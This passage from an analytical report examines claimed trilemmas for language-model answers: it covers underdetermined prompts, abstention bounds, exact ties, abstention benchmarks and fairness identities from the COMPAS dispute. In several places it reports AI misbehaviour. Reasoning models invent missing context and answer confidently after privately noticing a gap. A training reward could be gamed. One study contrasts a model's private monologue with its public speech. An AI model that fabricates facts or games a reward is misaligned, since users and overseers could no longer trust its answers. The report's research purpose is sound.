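These prompts are counterexamples to the formula, which covers every underdetermined prompt. They don't refute the conjecture as Venugopal words it, which is that a model cannot "always" have all three properties. This weaker claim requires only that a model cannot have all three on some underdetermined prompts, and the scholarship prompt might be one of them.

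The formal argument would count "Ana" as biased, because step 2 forbids every member of $S_x$ that the premises don't rank above the others. By that standard, a model can't name any of the three people without bias. Hardly anyone who worries about bias in language models uses the word this way.

### Choosing with a stated assumption

The definition of non-bias makes an exception for answers that state an assumption, but the formal argument omits this exception. The omission changes whether one of the most natural replies to the scholarship prompt, "Taking merit as the criterion, student A", counts as biased. The table applies Venugopal's definitions to five replies, using both versions of non-bias.

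| Reply | Strongly correct | Unbiased by the definition | Unbiased in the formal argument | Decisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Student A." | No | No | No | Yes |
| "Taking merit as the criterion, student A." | Depends on the reading | Yes | No | Yes |
| "A if merit decides, B if need does." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "They deserve it equally." | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| "I can't tell without knowing the criterion." | No, although Venugopal scores it as correct | Yes | Yes | No |

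Whether the second reply is strongly correct depends on how we read it. The premises don't entail that A should get the scholarship, but they do entail that A should get it if merit decides, because $F_x \cup \{\theta\} \models a$ holds exactly when $F_x \models (\theta \rightarrow a)$. On the conditional reading, a single reply is correct, unbiased and decisive according to the definitions, so the conjecture fails for the prompt that is supposed to illustrate it.

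A defender of the conjecture would have to choose the first reading. On that reading, the reply is decisive and unbiased but not strongly correct, so the claim about unbiased and decisive outputs is no longer vacuous. But the result isn't a trilemma, because correctness and decisiveness conflict by themselves when the answers are mutually exclusive, and the conjecture would be just as true without non-bias.

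Venugopal has a further reason for thinking that every choice involves bias. Selecting one answer from several requires some ordering principle, according to this argument, and we can represent the selection as

$$y = \arg\max_{a \in S_x} V_\theta(a, x)$$

meaning that the model outputs the answer with the highest value under its criterion $\theta$. But anyone can describe any choice in this way afterwards, by assigning the chosen answer a value of 1 and the others 0. The formula doesn't show that a criterion was at work. A model could also draw lots between the students and tell the user so. It would then name one of them without ranking either above the other.

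Both versions of non-bias also apply to one output at a time, whereas social bias often appears only as a pattern across many. For example, when users specify merit as the selection criterion, a model might name the candidate with better grades whenever that candidate is a man, but ask for the criterion again whenever that candidate is a woman. This is discriminatory, yet the question passes the test because it names nobody. Venugopal intends strict non-bias to be broader than the absence of social bias, but it misses some social bias.

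### Knowledge from outside the prompt

Venugopal illustrates strong correctness with the question "What is the capital of France?", whose single answer is Paris. But $F_x$ covers only what is explicitly available in the prompt, and this prompt doesn't mention Paris, so Lyon and Marseille are just as compatible with its premises. Taken literally, the definitions make the question underdetermined and the answer "Paris" incorrect, and the same goes for almost every factual question people ask.

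Venugopal reaches the answer "Paris" by adding "external factual knowledge" to $F_x$, without saying whose knowledge. If that knowledge includes every true fact, the question to the Oslo agent about the ferry date is not underdetermined, since the customer did choose a date. But the agent can't know that date, so this reading excludes the case that most resembles CAP.

The added knowledge could instead be whatever a particular model has learned or can look up. The same prompt may then be underdetermined for one model and not for another, so underdetermination is no longer a property of the prompt. For example, if the scholarship has a name and its rules are online, a model with a search tool can find the criterion. Venugopal argues that some failures arise from the structure of the request and not merely from the limitations of models. This is only true of requests where no model could have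 learned or looked up the missing fact or criterion, such as when the user hasn't decided on it yet.

Another oddity is that strong correctness doesn't require truth. If a prompt states that Lyon is the capital of France and then asks for the capital, its premises entail "Lyon", and "Paris" isn't a compatible answer. If the premises contradict each other, they entail everything, and $S_x$ is empty. Venugopal considers only prompts with at least one compatible answer.

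### Hedging and refusing

A second example is the question of whether Bengaluru, Mumbai or Delhi is the best city to live in. Venugopal lists the compatible answers as the three cities and "depends on criteria". In the formal argument, an output is decisive if it belongs to the set of compatible answers, so a model that answers "depends on criteria" counts as decisive. It also violates non-bias, because step 2 forbids the members of that set. Both results conflict with Venugopal's own discussion of the example, which describes a conditional answer as less decisive and more transparent.

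A third example, about whether a company should prioritise profit or its employees' well-being, also includes "balanced approach" among the answers. In the scholarship example, however, the set contains only A and B. The definitions don't determine whether a hedge belongs in the set, so whoever sets up the example decides whether hedging counts as useful.

Venugopal's sample refusal, "I cannot determine the best candidate without knowing the selection criterion", receives full marks for correctness, which means that the premises entail it. The premises are four facts about two students. They entail that A has the higher grades and that B has the greater need, but nothing about selection criteria or what a model can determine. The refusal is a true statement about the premises, but it doesn't follow from them. No premises could entail a bare question, such as "Does merit or need matter more?",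 because it isn't a statement.

Under the literal definition, then, the refusal is unbiased but neither correct nor decisive. A model can still be correct and unbiased if it gives both conditional recommendations, as in the third row of the table, or if it repeats that student A has an average of 9.5, which is not useful.

We could easily repair this fault by defining an output as correct if it asserts no answer beyond those the premises entail. Refusals and questions would then count as correct. Correctness becomes a safety property, like consistency in CAP, because a system can always satisfy it by asserting nothing. But this definition is new, and a sound result about model outputs also needs other new assumptions, including that the possible answers are mutually exclusive.

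### What survives

Venugopal's practical conclusions don't depend on the trilemma. Some refusals are right because the user has asked for a decision that the available information doesn't support. A concrete answer may depend on a preference that the user doesn't share and can't see. Calling two options equally good is also a claim that needs support. Measuring a model's helpfulness by counting refusals as failures will penalise it for refusing when it should.

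The argument doesn't rely on training, probabilities or text prediction, so its conclusions apply equally to a scholarship committee that knows only the same four facts. Applying the theorem to language models is therefore straightforward, and the weaknesses are all in the argument itself. Venugopal reports no experiments, so the paper doesn't establish how often users send underdetermined prompts or how models respond to them.

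The paper offers weaker versions of all three properties. Conditional correctness requires only that the answer follow from the premises and a criterion $\theta$. The weaker form of non-bias requires the model to disclose the criterion it used. Assistive utility includes help that falls short of a decision. Venugopal's recommended reply to the scholarship prompt is to select A if merit has priority and B if need does, and to ask for a weight if both matter. This reply satisfies all three weaker properties, so they don't conflict on this prompt.

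This scheme depends mostly on disclosing the criterion $\theta$. Conditional correctness by itself excludes almost nothing, because any answer is correct under some criterion. If $\theta$ is "the scholarship goes to the student whose name comes later in the alphabet", then B follows. A user can reject that criterion only if it is disclosed with the answer.

Venugopal also proposes a policy for answering. If only one answer is compatible, the model gives it. Otherwise, it asks for clarification when the user has supplied no criterion, gives conditional answers when several criteria are plausible, and makes a recommendation with stated assumptions when utility requires a decision. These cases overlap. The scholarship prompt states no criterion, at least two are plausible, and the user may need a decision today, so the policy recommends three different replies. It would probably be better to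 choose among them by weighing their drawbacks in each setting. In a chat, a clarifying question takes the user a few seconds to answer, and the model may then be able to give a reply that is correct, unbiased and decisive. An agent that works overnight may have nobody to ask, so a recommendation with a stated assumption is often more sensible.

### Other trilemmas modelled on CAP

Zeng, Ning and colleagues (2024) had already adapted CAP to language models in *The CAP Principle for LLM Serving*, a survey of techniques for running models on long texts. They use the initials for context length, accuracy and performance, where performance covers speed and cost. According to their principle, any one optimisation improves at most two of the three. For example, quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, which makes the model faster but may make it less accurate. Compressing prompts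 improves context length and performance, and giving an agent an external memory improves context length and accuracy. They found no technique that improves accuracy and performance together.

Zeng and colleagues accurately call the trilemma a guiding principle, not a formal theorem. It summarises the techniques they reviewed and concerns single optimisations, so it doesn't rule out improving all three goals by combining several. They treat the goals as matters of degree, and accept that users may regard a system as achieving all three if it is accurate enough for them. They attribute the conflict mainly to running transformers, the standard architecture of language models, on existing chips, and expect that future models and hardware may remove it. Such changes could not remove a limit established by an impossibility theorem about the same class of systems.

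The "Model CAP Theorem" of Ma and Shi (2025), in *Deep Manifold Part 2*, makes a stronger claim with less support. It holds that a single model cannot simultaneously maximise coverage (how much of the world it represents), accuracy and performance. The formal statement is

$$\text{Learning Complexity} = f(\text{Coverage}, \text{Accuracy}, \text{Performance})$$

but Ma and Shi don't specify $f$, and they give no proof. An equation with an unspecified function excludes no combination of values, since some $f$ fits whatever values a model has. They do argue informally that a model loses flexibility as it learns more complicated material, and use this to recommend many small models in place of one large one. That may or may not be good advice, but the "theorem" adds nothing to the case for it.

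In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) draws on experiments to propose the Coherence Trilemma, the hypothesis that a model instructed to behave safely cannot maintain internal coherence, external conformity and transparency together. Internal coherence includes agreement between the model's private monologue and its public speech. External conformity is compliance with the safety instructions, and transparency is an accurate account of the situation, including any harm in it. Fukui calls the trilemma an empirical regularity, not a mathematical impossibility theorem.

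The evidence comes from 1,584 simulated group conversations in 16 languages. Most used Llama 3.3 70B, and 80 used GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-Next-80B. Fukui interprets the results to mean that each model loses a different property. On this interpretation, Llama loses coherence because its public expressions of concern coincide with signs of distress in its monologue. Qwen loses conformity because, in Japanese, 69.0% of its protective speech consisted of general appeals to group harmony, compared with 93.9% for Llama and 96.2% for GPT-4o-mini. Fukui takes GPT-4o-mini to lose transparency because it produced almost no monologue (0.8% of its output in the same condition).

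Reading GPT-4o-mini as opaque makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because if a model had no internal conflict, its monologue would also contain no sign of conflict and the model would be counted as opaque. The measurements have problems too, most of which Fukui acknowledges. The indices count keywords, and the index of internal conflict didn't work for GPT-4o-mini. The safety instructions also didn't produce the expected increase in protective speech in the runs with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen, so it is unclear how they affected these models. Even with perfect measurements, three models that each lack one property would be weak evidence that no model can have all three.

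*How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in four models, none of which scored high on all three properties. It calls the second property external adaptiveness instead of conformity, and the two are not obviously the same. A planned experiment with 450 runs will vary the three demands directly to test whether the conflict is fundamental or a product of current training methods. A single model that reliably had all three properties would refute the trilemma. Fukui distinguishes this trilemma from impossibility results about the training process, such as the trilemma in *Position* (2025) about learning from human feedback.

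At the other extreme, *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) uses the word "trilemma" without claiming that anything is impossible. Their survey of 373 studies concerns the gap between what tests and training signals measure and what people want from a model. Its "Alignment Trilemma" consists of three questions to ask about any training method: whether it improved the score it was aiming at, whether that score is a valid measure of the intended goal, and whether the improvement persists under attacks and in new conditions. Ulurmak and Kurban describe this as an engineering checklist, cite CAP only as historical inspiration, and state that a method can improve on all three counts in a particular setting.

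## Assumptions under which a trilemma for model outputs holds

A model given the scholarship prompt lacks the user's criterion, just as the isolated server in the CAP proof lacks information it needs. This missing information is enough to prove a trilemma about model outputs. Another trilemma holds when the options are exactly tied. Both derivations are original to this report, but they adapt standard arguments from statistics and distributed computing.

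### Two users who send the same prompt

Suppose two users send a model the same text, and the model receives nothing else. One runs a fund that rewards good grades and needs the answer "student A". The other runs a hardship fund and needs "student B", so no answer is right for both.

Let $G_1$ be the set of answers that are right for the first user and $G_2$ the set for the second. The two sets have no answers in common. The model abstains with probability $r$, and its output falls in $G_1$ with probability $p_1$ and in $G_2$ with probability $p_2$. These probabilities are the same for both users because the model receives the same text from each. A user's error rate, $e_1$ or $e_2$, is the probability of getting an answer that is wrong for that user. Abstaining doesn't count as an error.

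1. The model can't do more than one of these three things at once, so $p_1 + p_2 + r \le 1$.
2. The first user gets a wrong answer whenever the model answers from outside $G_1$, so $e_1 = 1 - r - p_1$. In the same way, $e_2 = 1 - r - p_2$.
3. Adding the two gives $e_1 + e_2 = 2(1 - r) - (p_1 + p_2)$. By step 1, this is at least $1 - r$.

It follows that

$$e_1 + e_2 + r \ge 1$$

and if $e$ is the larger of the two error rates, then $2e + r \ge 1$.

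A model cannot guarantee that it never abstains, never gives the first user a wrong answer and never gives the second user a wrong answer, because all three together would make the left side 0. This is a genuine trilemma because any two of the guarantees can hold. A model that always outputs "student A" never abstains and never gives the first user a wrong answer, one that always outputs "student B" does the same for the second user, and one that always abstains gives neither user a wrong answer. The proof uses the requirement that the model serve both users instead of non-bias.

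With $k$ users, no two of whom share a right answer, the same steps show that the error rates add up to at least $(k-1)(1-r)$. The largest of them therefore satisfies

$$e \ge (1 - r)\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

With three or more users, a model that never abstains can be fully reliable for only one of them. Decisiveness therefore conflicts with reliability for any two users, and the result is no longer a trilemma.

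An example in *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) shows how quickly the bound grows. A dog owner says the prescription is 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A 10 kg dog needs 50 mg and a 30 kg dog needs 150 mg. If 20 owners with dogs of 20 different weights send this message, and the model always names a single dose, then for at least one of those owners the dose will be wrong at least 95% of the time.

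As with the Oslo agent, neither better training nor longer reasoning helps here, and the same prompt is a bad case for every model.

### The scholarship prompt in numbers

The table shows six rules for answering the scholarship prompt. For the last column, we assume that 70% of the users who send the prompt mean merit and 30% mean need.

| Rule | Error, merit users | Error, need users | Abstention | Average error |
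|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always name A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 30% |
| Always name B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| Name A with probability 0.7, otherwise B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 42% |
| Abstain 40% of the time, split the rest evenly | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 30% |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

In every row, the two error rates and the abstention rate add up to 1. No rule can lower this total, so the choice among the six rules determines who gets wrong answers and how often anyone gets an answer.

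Among rules that never abstain, always naming the student most users want has the lowest average error rate. If $w$ is the share of users in the largest group, the average error rate is at least $(1-r)(1-w)$, which is 30% here for $r = 0$. The average rises to 42% if the model names each student as often as users want that student, although this sounds fairer. However, always naming A gives every user with a hardship fund the wrong answer every time, which the average error rate does not show.

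The rule that abstains 40% of the time has the same 30% average error as always naming A, but it gives the right answer only 30% of the time, compared with 70%. Unlike always naming A, it treats both groups alike. If an error rate must be guaranteed for every user, 30% is the lowest possible with 40% abstention.

### Le Cam's two-point method

Users with different aims rarely write identical text. Someone who runs a merit fund might write "award" where someone else writes "grant", and a trained model may have learned the correlation between wording and aims. If it has, the bound is weaker, and we can calculate by how much with a standard statistical method.

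*Sample complexity of weak-signal latent-variable models* (2026) explains that Le Cam's two-point method starts with two possible states of the world that require clearly different answers but produce nearly the same data. An estimator that was accurate in both states could be used as a test to tell them apart, so if the data don't allow such a test, no estimator is accurate in both. Lucien Le Cam's 1973 paper, *Convergence of Estimates Under Dimensionality Restrictions*, connects how well a test can separate two parameter values with how precisely anyone can estimate the parameter.

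The method measures similarity by total variation distance, written TV, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same data. For two equally likely states with data distributions $P_0$ and $P_1$, *On Bayes Risk Lower Bounds* (2014) derives the inequality

$$\text{error} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1)\right)$$

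Here, the states are the users' two criteria, and the data are the texts the users send. Identical texts have distance 0, so the error is at least one half.

A version of the two-point method with general losses also covers abstention. It requires a separation condition, which Han (2021) gives in *Le Cam's two-point method*. For every possible action, the losses in the two states must add up to at least some number $\Delta > 0$. The larger of the two expected losses is then at least $\frac{\Delta}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV})$. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of ½. An answer that suits only one user has losses of 0 and 1, and an abstention has a loss of ½ for each user, so both add up to 1. An answer that suits neither user has a total loss of 2. Thus $\Delta = 1$. If the texts are identical, $\mathrm{TV} = 0$, so at least one user has an expected loss $e_i + r/2$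 of at least one half. Multiplying by 2 gives the missing-criterion bound, $2e + r \ge 1$, which is therefore the two-point method applied to identical data, with an abstention assigned half the loss of an error.

To see the effect of a hint, suppose that 65% of merit-minded users write "award" and the rest write "grant", that the proportions are reversed for need-minded users, and that their texts are otherwise the same. The total variation distance is 0.3, so a model that always answers has an error rate of at least 35% for one of the groups. Naming A when the user writes "award" and B when the user writes "grant" gives an error rate of exactly 35% for both. By teaching the model which words go with which aims, training can bring the higher of the two error rates down to 35%, but no lower.

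### What each assumption contributes

The bound depends on six assumptions. Most practical ways around it consist in making one of them false.

- *Same input.* Everything the model receives counts as input, including the operator's instructions, earlier messages and stored notes about the user. If any of these differ between the two users, the bound shrinks in proportion to $1 - \mathrm{TV}$. It disappears if the inputs always reveal which user is asking.
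- *Disjoint answers.* If one answer is right for both users, the model can always give that answer. This is why "Name a prime below 10" causes no trouble. With more than two users, the overlap can be partial. Suppose three users accept A or B, B or C, and A or C respectively. No answer satisfies all of them, but each answer satisfies two, so the lower bound for a model that never abstains drops from two thirds to one third. In general, if no answer is right for more than $m$ of the $k$ users, then $e \ge (1-r)(1 - m/k)$.
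- *One turn.* The proof assumes that the exchange ends with the model's first output. A model that may ask a question and answer after the reply receives different texts from the two users by the time it has to commit.
- *One answer.* A model that may give both answers with their conditions, such as "A if merit decides, B if need does", can satisfy both users in one reply. The dog owners need even less, because "5 mg for each kilogram she weighs" is right for all 20 of them. In the terms of the proof, such a reply belongs to every user's set, so the sets are no longer disjoint. This doesn't work where the output goes into a form with room for one name, or where an agent has to transfer the money itself.
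- *No outside information.* A search tool may find a scholarship's published rules, but a search that returns the same page to both users can't help if the criterion exists only in their heads. The model then needs something specific to the user, such as the minutes of the committee's last meeting.
- *A guarantee for every user.* The bound concerns the user who fares worst. Without that requirement, only the average matters, and a good guess can keep the average error low, as with the ferry dates.

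The last assumption probably matters most for ordinary chat. Strictly speaking, almost every question is ambiguous. Someone who asks when the First World War ended could mean the 1918 armistice or one of the later peace treaties. Nearly everyone means the armistice, so a model that asked which they meant would annoy far more people than it helped. Guessing the likely meaning is much harder to defend when a wrong answer would do serious harm, as a wrong dose would.

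### When a clarifying question is worth asking

A clarifying question counts as an abstention in the first turn. If the model always asks, $r = 1$, so it makes no errors and the bound holds trivially. In the second turn, the texts include the users' replies. If the users know and state their criteria, the model can tell the two texts apart and answer every user correctly.

The price is the user's time. Let $c$ be the cost of asking and $L$ the cost of a wrong answer. The best immediate guess has an expected cost of $(1-w)L$, where $w$ is again the share of the largest group. If the reply always settles the matter, asking is worthwhile when

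$$c < (1 - w)L$$

For example, suppose asking a question takes half a minute and a wrong answer wastes ten minutes. If 70% of users mean merit, guessing wastes three minutes on average, so the model should ask. If 97% mean merit, guessing wastes only 0.3 minutes on average, so the model should name A, preferably stating its assumption.

A reply may not reveal the user's criterion. If one user in five answers "whichever you think best" and the model still has to guess, asking avoids only 80% of the expected loss from guessing, and the condition becomes $c < 0.8(1-w)L$. The wording of the question also matters, because a yes-or-no question sorts users into at most two groups. With four possible criteria, at least two users with different criteria give the same reply, and the original bound applies to those two. A single open question about the criterion can distinguish all four.

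### What models do with missing information

The bound sets a minimum for errors and abstentions combined, but it doesn't determine how a model divides the total between them. In principle, a model can eliminate errors on underdetermined prompts by abstaining on all of them. Whether real models come close to this is an empirical question.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some of these questions rest on false premises or ask about events after the model's training, while others lack necessary information. They made some of the questions that lack information by taking mathematics and science questions and deleting all the context before the final question. They counted a reply as an abstention if it avoided a direct answer in any way, such as by asking for clarification, expressing uncertainty or answering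 only in part. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified the replies and was 88% accurate on a sample that people had labelled.

Models abstained almost perfectly on one dataset of unknown facts and almost never on a medical one. Size made hardly any difference among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. Reasoning models, which generate a long chain of intermediate text before they answer, did worse. Two of them abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. They often invented the missing context, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in the intermediate text.

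When Kirichenko and colleagues let one reasoning model write up to 4,096 tokens before answering, instead of 512, it solved more of the answerable problems. On the unanswerable ones, its abstention stayed the same or got worse, depending on the dataset. The bound would lead us to expect no improvement, since more reasoning about the same text can't supply a deleted number, but it doesn't explain why abstention got worse. The researchers suspect the training signal, which rewards confident, definite answers. They also found that a system prompt describing when to abstain raised abstention without causing many unnecessary refusals.

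These models, which included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about the best current ones. More recent evidence comes from small and medium-sized open models. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They used 500 questions from each of two benchmarks, AbstentionBench and one that included school mathematics problems with a single quantity removed. In the prompt, they warned the models that information might be missing and told them to abstain if it was.

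Every reasoning model did worse at abstaining than at answering. The ordinary versions of the same models showed the opposite pattern overall, which again points to the reasoning training. The reasoning models had typically identified the missing information by about a quarter of the way through their intermediate text, but they kept generating text. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports internal signs that a problem was unsolvable in models that still didn't abstain. So the models often failed to abstain even after correctly identifying the problem, and no theorem about missing information can explain that failure.

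Tsvilodub and colleagues also ran the task with people. They recruited 126 participants and kept the data of the 83 who passed an attention check. Each participant judged six questions as answerable or not, after seeing examples of both kinds. Participants recognised unanswerable questions more often than chance, but less reliably than answerable ones. All the reasoning models abstained less accurately than the participants did. The comparison is rough because the participants chose between two buttons while the models wrote free text.

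People and models also differed in how they filled the gaps when they answered anyway. A person asked who the prime minister is might name the one in their own country. A model was more likely to estimate a missing number, for instance by assuming a typical number of students on a campus and calculating with it. Like always naming student A, this approach guesses the most common case. The guess may work on average if that case is common enough, but it will nearly always be wrong when the missing quantity could be any of dozens of numbers.

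The researchers then trained four of the smaller models with a reward that combines accuracy and brevity. If the intermediate text has $n$ sentences and sentence $k$ is the first to mention missing information, the reward is

$$0.5 + 0.5 \cdot \text{accuracy} - 0.5 \cdot \frac{n - k}{n}$$

where accuracy is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise. A model could game this by mentioning the gap later, but in practice the texts became shorter instead, by 44% on average. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by 0.03, compared with 0.09 for a simple penalty on length. The same judge model scored both the training and the tests, so some of the gain may reflect that judge's habits. Still, the experiment is good evidence that training can change much of this behaviour.

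Prompts can change it as well. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that a correct answer would earn 1 point, a wrong one would lose 1 and "I don't know" would earn 0.4. The prompt also asked for a confidence estimate and listed principles such as truthfulness and humility. On obscure factual questions, GPT-5 mini normally answered 97% of the time, and 53% of its answers were wrong. With the new prompt, it answered 56% of the time, and about 36% of its answers were wrong. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 52% to 20% and right answers from 45% to 36%.

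Zong and colleagues used only questions with verifiable answers, so the result concerns gaps in the model's knowledge rather than in the prompt. But we can also apply the announced payoffs when the prompt leaves out a criterion. An answer that is right with probability $p$ earns $2p - 1$ points on average, which exceeds the 0.4 points for abstaining only if $p$ is above 0.7. The model should therefore name A if more than 70% of users mean merit and abstain if fewer do. At exactly 70%, both choices earn the same on average.

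AbstentionBench and the tests by Tsvilodub and colleagues both count a clarifying question as an abstention, so they measure whether a model avoids guessing, but not whether it asks for the right thing or uses the reply correctly. A model that answers every underspecified prompt with "I don't know" would score perfectly on abstention, though a user would much prefer a clarifying question.

### Exact ties

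A different impossibility arises when nothing is missing and the options are simply the same. Suppose an agent has to buy rice, and the prompt lists two offers:

- Seller 1: 5 kg of rice for 9 euros.
- Seller 2: 5 kg of rice for 9 euros.

Either choice is right for the buyer, so the missing-criterion bound doesn't apply. But the sellers may care how the agent chooses. A rule is decisive if it always picks exactly one offer, and neutral to labels and order if it picks the same offer after the offers swap labels and positions. When the offers are interchangeable, no deterministic rule is both decisive and neutral.

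To prove this, write $f(x)$ for the output on prompt $x$ and $\sigma$ for the operation that swaps the two offers. Neutrality means that $f(\sigma x) = \sigma f(x)$. Because the offers are identical, swapping them leaves the prompt unchanged, so $\sigma x = x$ and therefore $f(x) = \sigma f(x)$. But swapping turns "Seller 1" into "Seller 2" and vice versa, which changes any output that picks one offer, so $f(x)$ can't pick one.

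Any two of the properties are possible:

- Always taking the first offer is deterministic and decisive.
- Always abstaining is deterministic and neutral.
- Tossing a fair coin is decisive and neutral, if we take neutrality for a random rule to mean that the probabilities follow the offers.

Random output does not by itself make a model neutral. A neutral rule that abstains with probability $r$ must choose each of $n$ interchangeable options with probability $(1-r)/n$. A language model that samples its output may well name the first of two sellers 80% of the time, which is random and decisive but far from neutral. If many buyers use the same model, the first seller gets four times as many orders as the second. The simplest remedy is to let the model call a random-number generator.

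The AbstentionBench paper contains an example of such a tie. Its three joint first authors can't all be listed first, and according to a note, the author order was determined by random shuffling. Alphabetical order would have been deterministic and decisive, but not neutral between names.

### Angluin's symmetry argument

This proof adapts one from distributed computing. Angluin (1980), in *Local and Global Properties in Networks of Processors*, studied networks of identical processors that have to elect exactly one leader. Itai and Rodeh, in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, summarise her argument for a ring of four. Processors opposite each other start in the same state, run the same program and receive the same messages, so they remain in the same state. When one declares itself the leader, the one opposite does too, so either the ring gets two leaders or the algorithm never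 finishes.

The lecture notes *Leader election* state the general lemma that in a symmetric, deterministic system where equivalent processes start in the same state, there is a run in which they always stay in the same state. The proof proceeds round by round. If equivalent processes have the same state and their neighbours do too, they receive the same messages and move to the same next state.

Processors electing a leader can break ties in much the same ways as a model choosing between two sellers. If the processors have distinct identity numbers, the one with the highest number can become the leader, much as alphabetical order can settle a tie between people. Otherwise, they can choose at random. In a randomised algorithm by Itai and Rodeh, each of the $a$ processors still in the running becomes a candidate with probability $1/a$. If there is exactly one candidate, it becomes the leader.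 If there are several, only they continue, and if there are none, all $a$ processors try again. Two processors need two attempts on average, and for large rings the average approaches about 2.44. No fixed number of attempts is certain to be enough, because separate processors may keep making the same random choices. A single model choosing between two sellers doesn't have this problem, since it needs only one coin toss.

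Angluin's argument doesn't apply to the scholarship prompt because the students differ. Swapping their records between the labels A and B produces a different text, so the step $\sigma x = x$ fails. The rule "choose the student with the higher grades" is deterministic and decisive. It is also neutral, because it picks the student with an average of 9.5 regardless of label or position in the prompt. The rule may be wrong for a hardship fund, but that problem comes from the missing criterion.

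Venugopal's formal argument does not distinguish between options that are tied and options that nobody has said how to compare. Slightly improving one option shows the difference. If one seller lowers the price by a cent, the tie is over and the agent should buy from that seller, but if student A's average rises from 9.5 to 9.6, the user still has to say whether grades or need should decide.

The difference also affects how to interpret a test for order effects, which presents the same options in both orders and compares the choices. If a model picks whichever scholarship candidate comes first, the fault is avoidable, because a deterministic and decisive rule could ignore the order. If it always takes the first of two identical offers, it could become neutral only by abstaining or choosing at random.

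## Conflicting fairness criteria for learned predictors

The best-known impossibility results about fairness concern programs that sort people into two classes, such as likely and unlikely to repay a loan. Unlike the bound on underdetermined prompts, these results don't depend on a model lacking information. They follow from counting how often a program is right and wrong in each of two groups of people.

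These results became prominent through a dispute about COMPAS, a program that courts across the United States use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica compared defendants' COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years, and concluded that the program was biased against Black people. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reports that among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants had a high-risk label, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low-risk label.

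Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups, since about the same share of the people who received it in each group went on to reoffend. Both sides were right about the numbers but used different criteria of fairness, and no realistic predictor could have met all of them.

### An identity that links the error rates

The revised version of the paper, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), derives the conflict from four quantities, each measured separately in each group:

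- The base rate $p$ is the share of the group who reoffend.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of people with a high-risk label among those who don't reoffend.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of people with a low-risk label among those who do reoffend.

For a group of $N$ people, the derivation takes three steps:

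1. In this group, $pN$ people reoffend, and $(1-\text{FNR})\,pN$ of them have a high-risk label.
2. These correct labels make up a share PPV of all high-risk labels. For each correct label there are therefore $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones.
3. The wrong high-risk labels all belong to the $(1-p)N$ people who don't reoffend. Dividing the number of wrong labels by $(1-p)N$ gives the false positive rate.

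The result is

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1-\text{FNR})$$

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, this equation generally gives them different false positive rates. Suppose the PPV is 0.8, the FNR is 0.2 and each group has 1,000 people. In a group with a base rate of 0.5, 400 of the 500 people who reoffend have a high-risk label. So do 100 of the 500 who don't reoffend, which makes the FPR 0.20. In a group with a base rate of 0.25, 200 of the 250 people who reoffend have the label, as do 50 of the 750 who don't, so the FPR is about 0.067.

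This is a trilemma because any two of the three quantities can be equal. The table shows an example for each pair, using the same two base rates.

| Equal in both groups | Different | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV = 0.8, FNR = 0.2 | FPR | 0.20 | 0.067 |
| PPV = 0.8, FPR = 0.067 | FNR | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| FPR = 0.2, FNR = 0.2 | PPV | 0.80 | 0.57 |

Some fairness criteria are compatible even when base rates differ. In the last row, the predictor has equal error rates across groups and also equal overall accuracy, since it is correct for 80% of the people in each group.

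When two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the ratio of their false positive rates depends only on their base rates. Here the ratio is 3, because the odds $p/(1-p)$ are 1 in one group and one third in the other. A much better predictor, with a PPV of 0.95 and an FNR of 0.05, would have false positive rates of 5% and 1.7%. Its mistakes would harm fewer people, but the ratio would still be 3.

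### When the conflict disappears

If the base rates are equal, the identity allows every group to have the same PPV and error rates, though a predictor's error rates may still differ for other reasons. Perfect prediction also removes the conflict, even when base rates differ, because the PPV is then 1 and both error rates are 0 in every group.

The identity allows even an imperfect predictor to have equal PPV, FPR and FNR in groups with different base rates. Smola and Smola (2026) point out in *The Pokémon Theorem* that it is enough to have no false positives. A predictor that identifies 20% of future reoffenders in each group, and never labels anyone else high risk, has a PPV of 1, an FPR of 0 and an FNR of 0.8 in both groups. A useless predictor with no true positives can also have equal values across groups.

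For COMPAS, the base rates were 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white defendants. Together with the error rates above, these imply similar positive predictive values of about 62% and 59%. Given these values and base rates, the identity implies that some imbalance in the error rates was unavoidable, but not the particular imbalance that ProPublica found. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and FNR for white defendants as for Black defendants, its false positive rate for white defendants would have been about 28% instead of 23%, and there would have been no imbalance in the false negative rates.

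### The same conflict for risk scores

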